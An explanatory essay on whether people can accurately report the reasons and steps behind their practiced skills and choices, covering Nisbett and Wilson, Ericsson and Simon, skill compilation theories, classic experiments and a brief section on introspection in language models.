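# Confabulated reasons and what people can report about their practiced skills

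## The dispute over self-reports and the terms it needs

A self-report is a person's own account of what goes on in their mind. Doctors, employers, teachers and researchers regularly rely on such accounts when they ask people why they took a job, how they solved a problem, or how they knew that an engine was about to fail. Psychologists have argued for about a century over how far to trust the answers, and the modern form of the argument dates from two articles. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people mostly infer the causes of their own behavior, much as an onlooker would. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report what they were attending to, and that psychologists had been asking them for the wrong things. How far these conclusions conflict depends on what the person is reporting and how they were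 asked to report it.

### What a report can be about

A cook with twenty years of experience is salting a pot of lentil soup. She adds a few pinches, tastes, adds one more and stops. A trainee asks why she stopped. She says, "There's ham going in later, and ham is salty."

She may be telling him what she was attending to, in which case her report is true if she thought of the ham while her hand was over the pot. She may instead be describing the steps she went through: she tasted, compared the taste with some standard, allowed for the ham and for the water still to boil off, and stopped. Or she may be naming what caused her to stop. The trainee probably hears it as a cause, which is the strongest of these claims. She could have thought about the ham but stopped for another reason, perhaps because the salt dish was nearly empty or because her hand always stops after five pinches in a pot of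 that size.

A claim about a cause is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the cook says she stopped salting the soup because ham was coming, she implies that she would have gone on salting without it. But she salted this soup only once, with ham to come, and her thoughts at the time didn't include the case without ham. To test her claim, someone would have to give her many pots of soup, some with ham to come and some without, and measure the salt. Ericsson and Simon make the same point about experiments that compare two groups. A participant cannot answer from memory why she behaved differently from people in the other group, because her thinking never included that comparison.

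Confabulation means giving a sincere but false account of why one did something, without knowing that it is false. This definition excludes both lies and lucky guesses. If the cook makes up her explanation about the ham and happens to be right, she has not confabulated, although she reached her answer in the same way as someone who has. Confabulation often comes up in discussions of choice blindness, a person's failure to notice that someone has handed them an option they did not choose. Some people then explain why they preferred it.

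### Three ways of asking

The trainee could have asked the cook to think aloud. In a think-aloud report, a person says whatever passes through her mind while she does the task, without describing or explaining it to anyone. These reports tend to be fragmentary. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who says things like "carry the 2" and "let's see." The cook might say "flat," "bit more," "ham." Most people have a strong habit of explaining themselves to a listener, so researchers first give them a few warm-up problems to break the habit.

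He could also have waited until the pot was off the stove and asked her to recall what she had been thinking. This would be a retrospective report, which depends on how much she remembers. Working memory, called short-term memory in older papers, holds the small amount of information a person is attending to at the moment. Ericsson and Simon put its size at perhaps four familiar items, and a few seconds of other mental work can clear it. A cook who answers at once may still have the thought of the ham in working memory, but an hour later she has to search for it among her memories of other soups.

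The trainee asked for an explanation on request, an answer to "why did you do that?" or "how do you do that?" Such an answer may need inference as well as memory. The general question, "how do you know when a soup has enough salt?", is even less tied to any particular pot. The cook might answer it by recalling a few soups and generalizing, by imagining herself salting one, or by repeating what a teacher once told her, and her answer may sound the same in each case.

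Small differences in how a question is worded also matter. She can answer yes to "did you think about the ham?" without remembering anything. But if she mentions the ham unprompted while recounting her thoughts, and the detail fits what she did, it is much harder to explain how she could have produced it without remembering the thought.

### Accuracy, completeness, reactivity and privileged access

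A report is accurate if what it describes took place, and complete to the extent that it covers what took place. The cook's remark about the ham can be an entirely accurate report of a thought and still omit nearly everything else she did. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, divide errors along these lines into omissions and fabrications. They regard fabrications as usually more serious, since a researcher analyzes the invented thoughts along with the real ones. Omissions can also mislead a researcher who assumes that whatever goes unmentioned played no part. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, warned that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains." The temperature of the soup may have affected how salty it tasted to the cook even if she never mentions it.

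Reactivity is a change in performance caused by having to report on it. Few researchers will mind if talking only slows the cook down, but if it changes how she salts, they have studied the wrong process. Ericsson and Simon maintained in 1998 that thinking aloud, with proper instructions, doesn't change the sequence of thoughts, whereas describing and explaining often change performance, mostly for the better. The first claim is a little too confident. Russo and colleagues compared thinking aloud with silent work on four tasks and found that it changed accuracy on two. People chose better between gambles but were worse at mental addition. The trouble with addition was predictable because the task loads working memory heavily, but the gambles met the conditions under which the theory predicted no interference.

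The last of these terms, privileged access, means that a person has information about her own mental process that an equally well-informed outsider lacks. An accurate report does not prove that she has such access. If the trainee describes the soup to a cook in another kitchen, mentions the ham, and asks why anyone would stop salting early, the second cook will say "because of the ham." If his answer is as accurate as hers, her accuracy is not evidence that she looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson's rule is therefore that a report counts as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation.

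How much the observers know greatly affects the test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) showed observers every choice the other person had made and paid them for accuracy, which set a much harder standard to beat. The question was about attribute weights, meaning how strongly each feature of the options, such as price, affects a person's choices. People still described their own weights and methods more accurately than the observers did.

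Privileged access doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) compares it to looking through a kaleidoscope. The viewer sees something nobody else in the room can see, but may still misjudge the pattern. Someone who knows how the kaleidoscope works might even be able to correct them.

### The two positions

People asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, yet they talk fluently about why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson argued that the fluent answers come from theories about what generally causes what, rather than from observing the process itself. People learn some of these theories from their culture and put others together on the spot, then name whatever influence seems plausible. Many of the theories are sound, so many reports are correct, but an outsider with the same theories would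 have given the same report. In support, Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people denied influences that had affected them and credited others that had not. They still allow that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and that she knows her feelings and plans better than any observer does.

Ericsson and Simon asked how people produce reports. They treated talk as behavior for a theory to explain, like eye movements or response times, and proposed that people can report what is in working memory and whatever was there earlier and left a retrievable trace. When a question requires anything else, people have to infer the answer, and many false answers come from these inferences. Researchers should therefore collect thoughts as they occur and do the theorizing themselves. Ericsson and Simon objected strongly to colleagues who dismissed thinking aloud, along with every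 other kind of self-report, as "introspection." They considered carefully gathered reports a thoroughly reliable source of information.

Both positions are probably true to a large extent. Nisbett and Wilson accept that everyone knows certain private facts, and Ericsson and Simon noticed that these are the kinds of information their own model places in working memory. In the studies behind the pessimistic conclusion, people mostly reported causes, often after a delay, and sometimes said how they would have behaved in conditions they had never met. The optimistic conclusion rests mainly on people voicing their thoughts during a task or recalling them straight afterwards. So the cook can be good at reporting that she thought of the ham but poor at reporting how that thought affected her hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the later evidence and finds a similar split, with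 poor knowledge of causes and better support for reports of the stream of thought.

Some disagreement remains about the intermediate steps. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who said he knew exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name: he first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. They object that he still cannot say how he retrieved the uncle's name. Ericsson and Simon consider a series of such intermediate results good evidence about the process, even though it stops at a certain level of detail. Their view seems stronger, because nobody expects the man to describe his neurons, and he did remember the name by first thinking of his uncle's.

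### Why compiled skill is the hard case

Ericsson and Simon compared the effects of practice to compiling a computer program. A compiled program runs faster than one interpreted an instruction at a time, and it exposes fewer of the intermediate stages. Similarly, a compiled skill is one that a person has practiced until steps once taken one by one run as a unit, with few or no intermediate results in working memory. A trainee cook who tastes a dish, thinks "flat," adds a pinch of salt, stirs and tastes again could say all of it aloud. An experienced cook tastes and adds salt with few or no thoughts in between, so a think-aloud record of her salting might be perfectly accurate but contain almost no detail.

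She has spent twenty years collecting theories about salt and repeats them to trainees every week, so on Nisbett and Wilson's account she should answer fluently and confidently when asked to explain what she does. She may well be right, too, which makes the case harder to judge. Nisbett and Wilson expect auto mechanics to be reasonably accurate about how they weigh the signs of ignition trouble, but attribute this to the mechanics' knowledge of the rules of the trade. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that "we can know more than we can tell," meaning that people perform skills they cannot describe. Nisbett and Wilson added that people also sometimes tell more than they can know, and an expert explaining her craft may do both in the same explanation.

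Experts do not compile everything. Ericsson and Simon wrote in 1998 that experts who think aloud voice plans, evaluations and reasoning that contribute to their superior performance, and that these experts have not automated their thinking. This seems to conflict with their 1980 remark that an expert may be unable to report what a novice can. Both statements can be true if practice compiles the lower steps but leaves the planning reportable. The cook would then have no idea how she tells that the soup is nearly salty enough, but would clearly remember deciding to leave room for the ham.

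In a well-known experiment, people busy with another task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some mental processes also go unreported because people aren't attending to them, and that people could become aware of them by turning their attention inward. He acknowledges that the evidence so far is mostly indirect. If he is right about salting, the cook could learn to notice steps that now escape her. But if practice has removed the intermediate results, there is nothing left for her to notice, and trying to look may only make her salt the soup in a different way, with new steps that she then reports accurately.

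### Language models

Similar questions now come up about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which readily give reasons when a user asks for them. A language model generates text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it runs calculations on the text so far. The internal numbers it computes, called activations, determine how likely each possible next piece is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, then give it further training, called fine-tuning, on narrower material such as sample answers. Many models also write out reasoning before an answer, known as a chain of thought, and the answer is computed from text that includes this reasoning. An explanation given after the answer is generated in the same way and is not guaranteed to describe the activations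 behind the answer. Researchers have applied the outsider test to these systems. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge the setting that controls how random their own output was, and had other models judge it from the prompt and the text alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarizes the result as showing no advantage from self-reflection. In another experiment, however, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey covering both kinds of work, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

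## How practice removes the steps a person could report

In 1982, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a detailed theory of how practice resembles compiling a program. A revised version is part of ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that he and his colleagues developed. The theory starts by distinguishing facts, which people can usually state, from rules for action, which they usually can't. Someone who has just read a recipe has facts about salting soup but no rules for it, so she has to recall the facts one at a time and work out what to do about each.

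### Merging rules

A rule in ACT-R pairs a condition with an action, in the form "IF the situation is like this, THEN do that." Beginners already have general rules for following any kind of instructions. These rules bring the relevant facts into working memory and act on them, which is slow and fails whenever a fact doesn't come to mind.

*Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) traces how Anderson's account of practice changed. He originally called the process knowledge compilation and divided it into two steps, one that inserts a specific fact into a general rule and one that combines a series of rules into a single rule. By 1998 he had abandoned the idea, partly for lack of evidence and partly because models using it learned faulty rules and got stuck in endless loops. Taatgen and Anderson brought it back in 2002 in a stricter form, which does both steps at once and allows each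 rule to look up at most one fact.

Suppose a participant has memorized a list of pairs, one of which is "harbor" and 4. The experimenter tells her to type the matching digit whenever a word appears. At first she relies on three general rules:

- Rule 1: IF there is a word on the screen, THEN recall the instruction for this task.
- Rule 2: IF the instruction in mind is to find the matching digit, THEN recall the pair that contains the word.
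- Rule 3: IF a pair is in mind, THEN type its digit.

When "harbor" appears, she goes through four states that she could report: seeing the word, remembering the instruction, remembering the pair, and typing 4. Two of them lie between the word and the key press. Because Rules 1 and 2 keep firing one after the other, practice merges them:

- Rules 1 and 2 merged: IF this is the word-and-digit task and there is a word on the screen, THEN recall the pair that contains the word.

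The instruction is now part of the rule, so she no longer has to remember it. She has three states left to report, with only the pair in between. A further merger removes that as well:

- All three merged: IF this is the word-and-digit task and "harbor" is on the screen, THEN type 4.

Now she sees the word and types the digit, with no step in between for her to report. She could never report the rules themselves. As a beginner, she could report the facts that the rules brought to mind, but she no longer needs those facts.

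The count relies on Ericsson and Simon's assumption that people can report whatever they have just retrieved. Anderson's group has some evidence that reports do change in this way. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes experiments in which participants memorized eight examples, each of which followed a different rule, and then spent four or five days applying the rules to new cases. With practice, people who were thinking aloud stopped mentioning the examples. They also became better at using each rule in the direction they had practiced than in reverse. A merged rule would produce this difference because it leads only from the word to the digit, while the fact that "harbor" goes with 4 can answer a question about either one.

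Practice can merge only some rules. The last rule in the example works only for "harbor," so the participant needs a separate one for every other word. Taatgen and Lee therefore expect people to learn such rules only for situations that come up often. Someone may learn to answer 6 at once for 1 + 2 + 3, but when she adds 9, 3 and 4 she will still get 12 first and can report it. Two rules also cannot merge if the second depends on something the person has yet to see, hear or taste. On this theory, a cook with twenty years of practice should still be able to report that the soup tasted flat, even if she no longer thinks between tasting it and reaching for the salt.

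### Recalling the answer instead

Alternatively, practice may leave the old procedure unchanged, and people may simply stop using it. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes that a beginner works out each answer by some general method and each time stores a separate memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, she starts working it out while these memories also come back, and she uses whichever answer arrives first. Eventually, the remembered answer always arrives first.

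Logan's example is a child learning to add. To add 3 and 2, she counts one, two, three, four, five, and could report the four numbers she counted before the answer. An adult remembers that the answer is 5. Adults can still add by counting, but if they said they had just done so here, their report would be false.

The theory also explains why practice helps a lot at first and less later. The more memories of a problem a person has, the sooner she is likely to retrieve one of them, but each additional memory makes less difference. The time a task takes, T, then follows a power law, T = a + bN⁻ᶜ, where N is the number of practice trials. The constant a is the fastest time the person can reach, b is how much slower she was at the start, and c is how quickly she learns.

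The theories predict different reports. If rules merge, a person's account of her steps should get shorter gradually, losing first the instruction and later the pair. Logan's theory implies that she can report either all the steps of a given trial or none of them. A child halfway through learning her sums would sometimes count all the way to 5 and sometimes not count at all. The theories also differ on whether the remark "I just remembered it" is accurate. It is true and complete if the person has switched to recall, but slightly wrong if her rules have fully merged, because she no longer recalls the pair before typing the digit.

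Rickard tested Logan's theory in 1997 with made-up arithmetic problems. His participants had switched entirely to recall by about the 60th time they saw each problem. Logan had predicted that their times would follow the power law overall, but they followed it only within each method, so the switch has better support than Logan's explanation of the speed-up. Anderson and colleagues also found that people who had practiced a rule for long enough began to recall particular examples instead of applying it. Recall is probably the better account where the same problems keep coming back, but it works less well for the cook, because each soup is slightly different.

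### Losing the cue and the reason

The participant who types 4 can at least name the cue she responded to, because the word is on the screen, but a cook may not be able to name hers. Suppose the cook's first chef taught her to stop salting when she could taste the salt at the sides of her tongue. As a beginner she recalled this instruction at every tasting, so she had the cue in words when she used it. Once the instruction has become part of a rule, the sensation alone makes her stop, and she no longer needs to name it. She might then report every thought she had while salting and still not know what made her stop.

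People can also lose the reason they do something a particular way. Taatgen and Lee built a model that learns a simulated air traffic control task, and they describe how it might learn from landing a DC-10 on the short runway once. The next time a DC-10 arrives, the model retrieves that success and repeats it. After enough repetitions, the two steps merge into a rule that DC-10s go on the short runway. In the actual task, DC-10s can land there only in some weather and runway conditions, but the rule includes neither these conditions nor the earlier landing it came from. A human controller with the same rule could accurately say where he puts DC-10s, but to say why, he would have to remember that first landing or come up with a reason from what he knows about aircraft.

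Reasons are easy to lose because people can usually act without them. An apprentice can follow the instruction to salt the beans late without being told why. Ericsson and Simon caution that the reasons for many ordinary activities "may not be available directly or even at all." But people need not lose the reasons and the steps together. A driver may have no steps to report between seeing brake lights and pressing the pedal, but can easily say that she saw the lights and didn't want to hit the car in front.

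When an instruction becomes part of a rule, the original memory of it remains. In ACT-R a fact fades if nobody uses it, but talking about it counts as use, and the cook repeats her chef's advice to trainees every week. So when someone asks how she knows when to stop salting, she remembers the advice as readily as she did when she depended on it. The advice may still describe what she does, since her rule came from it. But she has salted thousands of soups since then, and she may now respond to something else, such as how the broth looks on the spoon. She cannot tell whether she still follows the advice just by thinking about it.

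### Skills that people cannot describe

People with amnesia can learn skills without remembering that they learned them. Shanks and St. John (1994) note in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* that these patients are very bad at recalling what they have studied but show little or no impairment on tests of other kinds of learning, such as motor skills. In 1980 Cohen and Squire proposed that amnesia damages the learning of facts but leaves the learning of procedures normal or nearly so, which fits Anderson's division well.

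What amnesia implies about reports is less clear. A patient may have been able to say what he was doing while he practiced, and then forgotten it along with the rest of the session. Shanks and St. John note that researchers had hardly studied whether amnesic patients are aware of what they are learning at the time. Some of what the patients retain also isn't skill. For example, after seeing an unknown person's name, they become more likely to judge it famous. Reber (2013) attributes much of the long argument in this field to researchers defining such memory by what it lacks. They require that it not depend on the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain needed for remembering facts and events, or that it not involve awareness, and it is impossible to prove either absence.

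The best-known evidence from people without brain damage comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, participants ran a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and tried to keep production at 9,000 tons. If workers are counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the program worked out production like this:

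new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Someone who had just produced 5,000 tons and then hired 800 workers would get 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of the trials, the program randomly raised or lowered the result by 1,000 tons, so anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counted as a hit. In another task, participants tried to make a computer "person" friendly, and its attitude too depended on both its previous attitude and what they typed.

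Participants hit the target more often in their second set of 30 trials than in their first, but they got no better at answering written questions about how the system worked. Those who controlled the system well tended to answer fewer questions correctly. In another experiment, Berry and Broadbent explained the system's rule to one group between the two sets of trials. This group then did better on the questions than people who had received no explanation, but no better at controlling the system. They could state the rule but were apparently not using it.

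Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, repeated the sugar factory experiment with 38 students. The students averaged 7.6 hits in the first 30 trials and about 9 in the second, a rise small enough to be due to chance. They then answered 12 questions about what the factory would produce next and got about five right, counting answers one step off as correct. Someone guessing at random would have got three at most, so the students had learned something they could report.

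Buchner and colleagues also offered a simple explanation for why good controllers might do worse on the questions. There are 144 combinations of previous output and number of workers, and the students saw an average of only about 20 of them in each set of trials. A person who reaches 9,000 tons and keeps hiring 900 workers sees the same few combinations, while someone who keeps missing the target sees more of them and so is better prepared for questions drawn from the whole range. In their experiments, better controllers had seen fewer combinations, and people who had seen more answered more questions correctly, although these relationships held only under certain conditions.

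### Asking for the wrong knowledge

Shanks and St. John had already objected more broadly that studies like Berry and Broadbent's may test people on knowledge they never used. A participant could run the sugar factory fairly well by remembering what worked before, such as hiring 700 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. She might be fully aware of these memories and still do badly on questions about the general relationship between workers and sugar output. Relying on such memories would also explain why learning the relationship didn't help people control the factory. So before researchers conclude that people are unaware of what they learned, they need to show that their questions covered the knowledge that guided performance.

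An older experiment shows how easily researchers can get this wrong. In the 1950s psychologists asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plurals but couldn't say what the murmur was for, so the psychologists concluded that they had learned without awareness. In 1961 Dulany showed that people had been following a different rule, which was to stay in the same category as the previous word. Someone who says "emeralds" and looks for another jewel is likely to say "rubies," which is also plural. People knew they were doing this, but the experimenters hadn't asked about it.

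Shanks and St. John also require a test of awareness to detect everything a person consciously knows. They doubt that open questions can do this. In studies of letter strings built on hidden rules, people describe only part of what they have learned, but they show much more when they pick out familiar pairs of letters or choose which letter could come next. Shanks and St. John count these choices as signs of conscious knowledge.

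This is a strong objection to the claim that people learn unconsciously. It is a weaker defense of ordinary explanations, because a trainee who asks a cook how she salts soup hears only what the cook can say unprompted, even if she might recognize much more. Berry and Broadbent's participants had also done only 60 trials, far less practice than twenty years of cooking. They may have been unable to describe the system because they had never put its workings into words, whereas an expert may once have had the words and stopped needing them. More practice can even help people describe a system. Sanderson found that people's descriptions of a simulated transport system became somewhat more accurate as their control improved.

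Ericsson and Simon themselves wrote in 1980 that processes people repeat many times tend to become automated, so that by the later trials of an experiment the accessible intermediate states are "few or nonexistent" and people have less to report. This makes it hard to question someone at the end of a long session. She has forgotten most of the steps she went through on the early trials, and the recent trials, which she remembers better, had few steps to notice.

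## How people arrive at reasons for what they did

People usually give a reason when asked why they did something, even if they have forgotten their steps or never had any to notice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly infer these reasons. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there.

### From the question to the answer

Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the man inferred his reason, although he seems to be reporting something he observed in himself. He remembers the guests, the music and his own good mood, but he doesn't remember one causing another. So he asks himself why people generally enjoy parties, and the obvious answer is that they like the other guests. He quickly checks that none of his enemies were there, then gives his answer as confidently as if he had observed the cause directly.

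When someone explains why he enjoyed a party, he can name only causes that come to mind and that seem like the kind of thing that makes people enjoy parties. Both requirements lead to predictable mistakes. People rarely mention things that didn't happen, such as a friend's failure to smile, because these are hard to notice. They also tend to overlook causes that seem too small for their effects. When Storms and Nisbett asked insomniacs why they slept so little, the insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety rather than overheated rooms or irregular hours.

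Still, this way of finding a reason often works. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. He will be right, but anyone else who had heard about the incident could give the same reason, so his answer is not evidence of privileged access.

A person can sometimes explain himself better than an onlooker could because he knows more of his history. A man who has always hated it when strangers slap him on the back can use this to explain why he disliked someone at the party. Nisbett and Wilson say he has private knowledge of facts but draws the same kind of inference from them as an onlooker would. The cook who says she stopped salting because ham was coming may likewise be relying on what she knows about her habits.

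People don't feel that they are guessing when they arrive at reasons this way. Nisbett and Wilson expect them to be most certain when there are few possible causes and one of them is obvious, whether or not it had any effect. People also rarely discover their mistakes in everyday life. For example, an insomniac who blames stress may sleep soundly in the most stressful week of his life, but he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

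### The stocking display

The best-known evidence comes from two surveys that Nisbett and Wilson ran in shops. They asked 378 passers-by to judge four different nightgowns and another 52 to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was the best quality and then explained the choice. The researchers tried and failed to influence people with the smell of the garments, but they noticed that people strongly favored whatever was on the far right.

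*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the figures for the stockings from a fuller 1978 report. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so about 21 people chose the pair on the far right and 6 the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

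Later studies found that position often affects choice, but not always in the same direction. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found a preference for the rightmost item in only one spatial arrangement. Kruglanski and colleagues found the same preference with athletic socks, but only when passers-by were short of time. Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets preferred the middle, taking 52% of items from the middle row when a product filled three rows. Medical Xpress (2011) describes a similar result with real socks in a vertical column, where most people took the middle pair. But when Nakajima and colleagues repeated Christenfeld's study in Japan, shoppers slightly favored the right. Of 616 items in four-row displays, they took 181 from the rightmost row and 127 from the leftmost.

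Nakajima's explanation is that most people reach with their right hand. In an earlier experiment, he and other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led people to pick products with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost of four places, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. Reaching probably explains less about the stockings, since those shoppers only had to say which pair was best. In their field studies, Nakajima and colleagues counted choices without asking for reasons, so their results support only the half of the original finding that concerns what people chose.

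Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question the other half. They set four criteria for testing whether people are aware of what influenced them:

- Reliability: the answers should not depend on things that had no effect on the choice, such as a wish to look sensible.
- Relevance: the questions should be about information the person actually used.
- Immediacy: the questions should come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards.
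- Sensitivity: people should have the best conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had when they chose.

The stocking survey does well on immediacy, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen. It probably does fairly well on sensitivity too, if the stockings were still on display. Its reliability is more doubtful because, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, people may have denied the influence of the stockings' position to avoid looking foolish.

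Newell and Shanks think the survey clearly fails on relevance, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller's 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson. People usually look at such items one at a time from left to right, and the fuller report confirmed that these shoppers did. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the last, and all four pairs are identical, she will end up with the one on the far right. Its position determined when she looked at it, but she was judging quality throughout. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's, a choice nobody would attribute to the unconscious influence of the day of the week.

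This is a good defense of the shoppers' denials, but a weaker one of their reasons. A shopper who said that her pair was better made was wrong, because the pairs were identical. If she was following this rule, a complete explanation would also have mentioned that she favored the later pair in a tie. The rule also can't fully explain the choices, since everyone who followed it exactly would have chosen the rightmost pair, and only 40% did. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers how they had compared the stockings, so it is unclear whether the shoppers could have said.

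*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, objects more broadly that researchers have expected people to introspect the causes of a decision, when they should have asked about the process of deciding. It also objects to equating introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it later. If this is right, the survey provides little evidence about whether a shopper can notice herself comparing one pair with the next. But someone who asks her "why did you choose that one?" wants to know the cause, and the survey is still a good reason to be cautious about her answer.

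The shoppers explained their choices after making them, but people who have to find reasons before they judge may judge differently. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a later book by Newell and Shanks, discusses an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which students tasted and rated five jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was only 0.11 for the students who had explained their tastes.

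Perhaps looking for reasons made the students give too much weight to features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness. Newell and Shanks point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed up the jams. Newell and Shanks also note that the students' reasons closely matched their own ratings. The reasons may therefore have been a fair account of the judgments these students made, even if they would have judged differently without having to explain.

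### Hints that people did not credit

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered around the room and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

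Most of the people who solved Maier's problem after he set a cord moving said that the solution had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left to try. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before giving that hint, Maier showed some people another one, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help anyone solve the problem. All of these people said that the twirling had helped them and that the moving cord had not. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution, so it is the more plausible cause.

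Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the people who correctly named the moving cord may have been guessing. This is possible, but the useless hint shows only that people can be misled when a more plausible cause is available. Some of those who named the cord may have remembered noticing it move and getting the idea from it. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to describe.

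Their own experiments mostly used words instead. In one, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples from several categories, such as detergents. Those who had memorized the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cases, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

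Some of these reasons may have been true. About half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, and a mother's detergent could easily have helped the others too. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. But the students don't seem to have been very aware of the influence. For some words nobody reported one, and for one word more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs had probably influenced.

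People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read part of John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made almost no difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

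Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in general. But most of the influences the researchers expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. Their predictions were no more accurate overall than the participants' reports.

Smith and Miller suspected that Nisbett and Wilson had another reason to distrust what participants told them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill and been told it would cause trembling and palpitations. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. According to the theory behind the experiment, they had decided that the pill was causing their symptoms, but only 3 of the 12 people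 interviewed remembered thinking so. In a typical answer, one participant said that they had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks.

Smith and Miller point out that such denials threaten the theory unless people are unable to observe their own reasoning. Perhaps the participants never reasoned about the pill. Nisbett and Wilson reply that, whatever the participants were thinking, what they heard about the pill made them accept more shock, and they didn't mention it. This is a fair reply if the question is whether people know what influenced them, but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned without knowing it.

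A psychology professor who took part in Maier's experiment said that he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson treat this like their acquaintance's memory of his uncle's name. In their view, the image may have helped him, but it was a content of his mind rather than the process that solved the problem. Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson never define the process that people supposedly cannot report. If every step a person reports counts as content, no report could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong. Their claim is easier to test when they compare people's reports with observers' guesses.

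### Observers who gave the same reasons

Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and the participants kept saying that the other people had made no difference. When the researchers described the experiments to people who had not taken part, they also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

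Nisbett and Bellows tested the comparison more thoroughly by having participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who had not seen the file, said how such details would affect their own ratings.

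| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. Most people know that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent, but fewer know that expecting to meet a person can make them rate her more favorably. On the other three ratings, participants' reports had little to do with the real effects but still closely matched the observers' guesses.

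Smith and Miller argue that Nisbett and Bellows used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the data, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. The published correlations are a weak basis for denying that access. Each one compares averages for only five details, so a correlation of .11 is compatible with a strong relationship or with none. Averages also cannot show whether the readers who disliked the woman for spilling her coffee were the same ones who said so.

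Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that prevents participants from knowing them. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about experiments that compare groups. Participants each read only one version of the file, so they could only guess how they would have rated the woman if they had read another version.

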